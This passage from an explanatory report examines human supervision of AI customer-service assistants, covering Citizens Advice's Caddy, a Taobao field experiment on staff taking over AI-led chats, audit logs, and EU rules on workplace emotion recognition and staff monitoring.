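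Approval takes time too, so some advisers asked to approve low-risk answers themselves, and Citizens Advice was considering this for experienced staff. It also hoped to build a bank of checked answers that needed no further review. *Building better frontline services* describes Caddy as sending answers for human checks "when needed", whereas earlier accounts describe a check on every answer. More than 40 offices use Caddy and over 70 are waiting. Advisers give it a 90% approval rating, which measures their opinion of the tool rather than supervisors' approval of its answers.

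As the checks become selective, Citizens Advice will need to audit answers that skip the checks as well as those that supervisors approve. Otherwise, an error in the bank of checked answers could reach many clients without anyone looking at it again.

### When the AI talks and staff step in

Alibaba has also tested the reverse of live assistance, in which the AI talks to the customer and a human supervises. Its experiment on Taobao in August 2024, published in May 2026, covered 647 staff and 680,676 chats. For 17 days, 302 randomly chosen workers supervised an AI in standard cases while handling other chats themselves. The other 345 handled all their chats without the AI.

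Standard cases made up only 5.8% of all chats. In these, access to the AI shortened chats by about 15% but lowered ratings by 0.41 points out of five. Repeat contacts showed no clear change, though the data are compatible with a rise of up to about five points. A second analysis, by hour instead of by day, found an increase.

Staff could take over a chat whenever they chose. Monitoring software could also hand them one if the problem exceeded the AI's abilities or the customer seemed frustrated. The researchers compared each type of chat with similar ones handled entirely by humans:

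| What happened | Share of chats the AI started | Chat length | Repeat contacts within seven days | Customer rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The AI finished alone | 35.0% | −48% | no clear change | −0.86 |
| Software flagged a problem beyond the AI's abilities | 44.1% | +21% | no clear change | no clear change |
| Software flagged a frustrated customer | 8.6% | +50% | +6.0 points | −0.93 |
| A human stepped in first | 12.3% | +10% | −3.2 points (weak evidence) | −0.52 |

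The paper reports differences in logarithms as if they were percentages, which exaggerates large falls and understates large rises. The table gives the chat length figures converted to actual percentages.

When the AI lacked an ability, a human could take over and produce an ordinary result, but this took extra time. Frustrated customers were harder to help. When staff took over those chats, they sent an average of 8.9 messages, compared with about 10 in the other two groups, and offered fewer solutions. The researchers think staff made less effort because they saw little chance of recovery. They conclude that stepping in early matters, because the software usually detected frustration late in the chat.

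The comparison probably exaggerates the harm from late takeovers. The researchers matched chats on factors such as problem type and customer history, but they selected this group because the customers had become frustrated. Some of those customers would have been angry with a human too. Staff also chose when to step in early, and may have picked the chats that were easiest to save. Randomly varying how quickly the software alerts a human would be a better test.

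Staff with the AI also did better in the chats they handled themselves, where they received ratings 0.09 points higher and finished 1.8% faster. They switched away from those customers less often, apparently because the AI had taken on some of their work. Pay may have encouraged this, since staff earned a quality bonus for these chats but were paid only by volume for standard cases. The control group had the same pay rules, so pay alone can't explain the difference.

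In the earlier Taobao experiment, where humans did the talking, access to the assistant slightly raised ratings. The two experiments covered different staff and chats, so they can't show how much of the difference in ratings comes from whether a human or the AI does the talking. A human speaker can stop a wrong suggestion before the customer sees it, but a supervisor may take over after the AI has promised 90 days. The record for a supervised AI therefore needs to include the time of each takeover, who or what triggered it, and everything the AI had told the customer by then.

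### The cost to staff

A log detailed enough to explain one false statement also lets managers watch someone all day. It can show how long a speaker paused, how often they rejected the AI's advice and which customers they left waiting. Staff will learn to accept drafts they doubt if managers rank them by how often they accept drafts, and they may reject good drafts to look careful if they are ranked by how often they catch errors.

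Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned AI that infers workers' emotions from biometric data such as their voices or faces, except for medical or safety reasons. *Prohibited practices*, a page by the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, gives the example of a call centre that uses webcams and voice recognition to track employees' anger. The ban also covers remote workers, according to Wolters Kluwer's *The Prohibition of AI Emotion Recognition Technologies in the Workplace*.

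According to CMS's *EU Commission issues guidelines on prohibited AI practices part II*, the ban doesn't cover inferring a customer's emotions, or inferring emotions from written text. A company may therefore use software to detect anger in a caller's voice but generally not in the employee's. A tool that analyses both voices would have to separate them. In a chat, software could score an employee's messages for irritation without breaching this ban.

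Technology's Legal Edge's *EU AI Act Spotlight on Emotional Recognition Systems in the Workplace* (2025) points out that the European Commission's guidelines seem to allow emotion recognition for employee training if the results don't reach human resources or affect the employee's job. The Act itself doesn't contain this disputed exception, so a company that relies on it takes a legal risk.

According to ActuIA's *HR Tools and Artificial Intelligence*, monitoring performance without inferring emotions is legal, but it can count as a high-risk use, and the EU has postponed its rules for those uses. The EU's general data protection law already requires employers to have a specific purpose for collecting data about staff and to collect only what that purpose requires. An employer that keeps a log to investigate false statements shouldn't also use it to rank staff by typing speed.

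Unions have asked for better records of AI and for limits on data about workers. In 2017, UNI Global Union, an international federation of service-sector unions, called for AI systems to carry an "ethical black box" that records their decisions, and for workers to have access to data collected about them. These demands are compatible if the record mainly covers what the assistant does and the speaker can see it too.

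Not all staff who use these tools see them as a threat. *Benefits and Barriers to Human-AI Teaming for Crisis Counseling* (2026) reports that 80.4% of the crisis counsellors surveyed agreed that their AI assistant improved efficiency, and 69.6% agreed that it enhanced their skills. One called it "a nice protective shield" after it pointed out a family relationship the counsellor had missed. Counsellors who value the assistant for catching what they miss may still object to a manager using it to check their work.

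A company can reduce the conflict by giving managers only team totals and letting a named investigator open an individual's record only after a complaint or a serious error. Speakers should be able to reject suggestions without justifying each rejection, and bonuses shouldn't depend on acceptance. These limits make it slower to identify someone who routinely sends drafts unread, but reviewers can still offer private coaching based on a sample of that person's work. Speakers also need access to the full record when someone accuses them of an error. For the speaker who sent the 90-day promise, the record may be the only proof that the 30-day rule never appeared on the screen.
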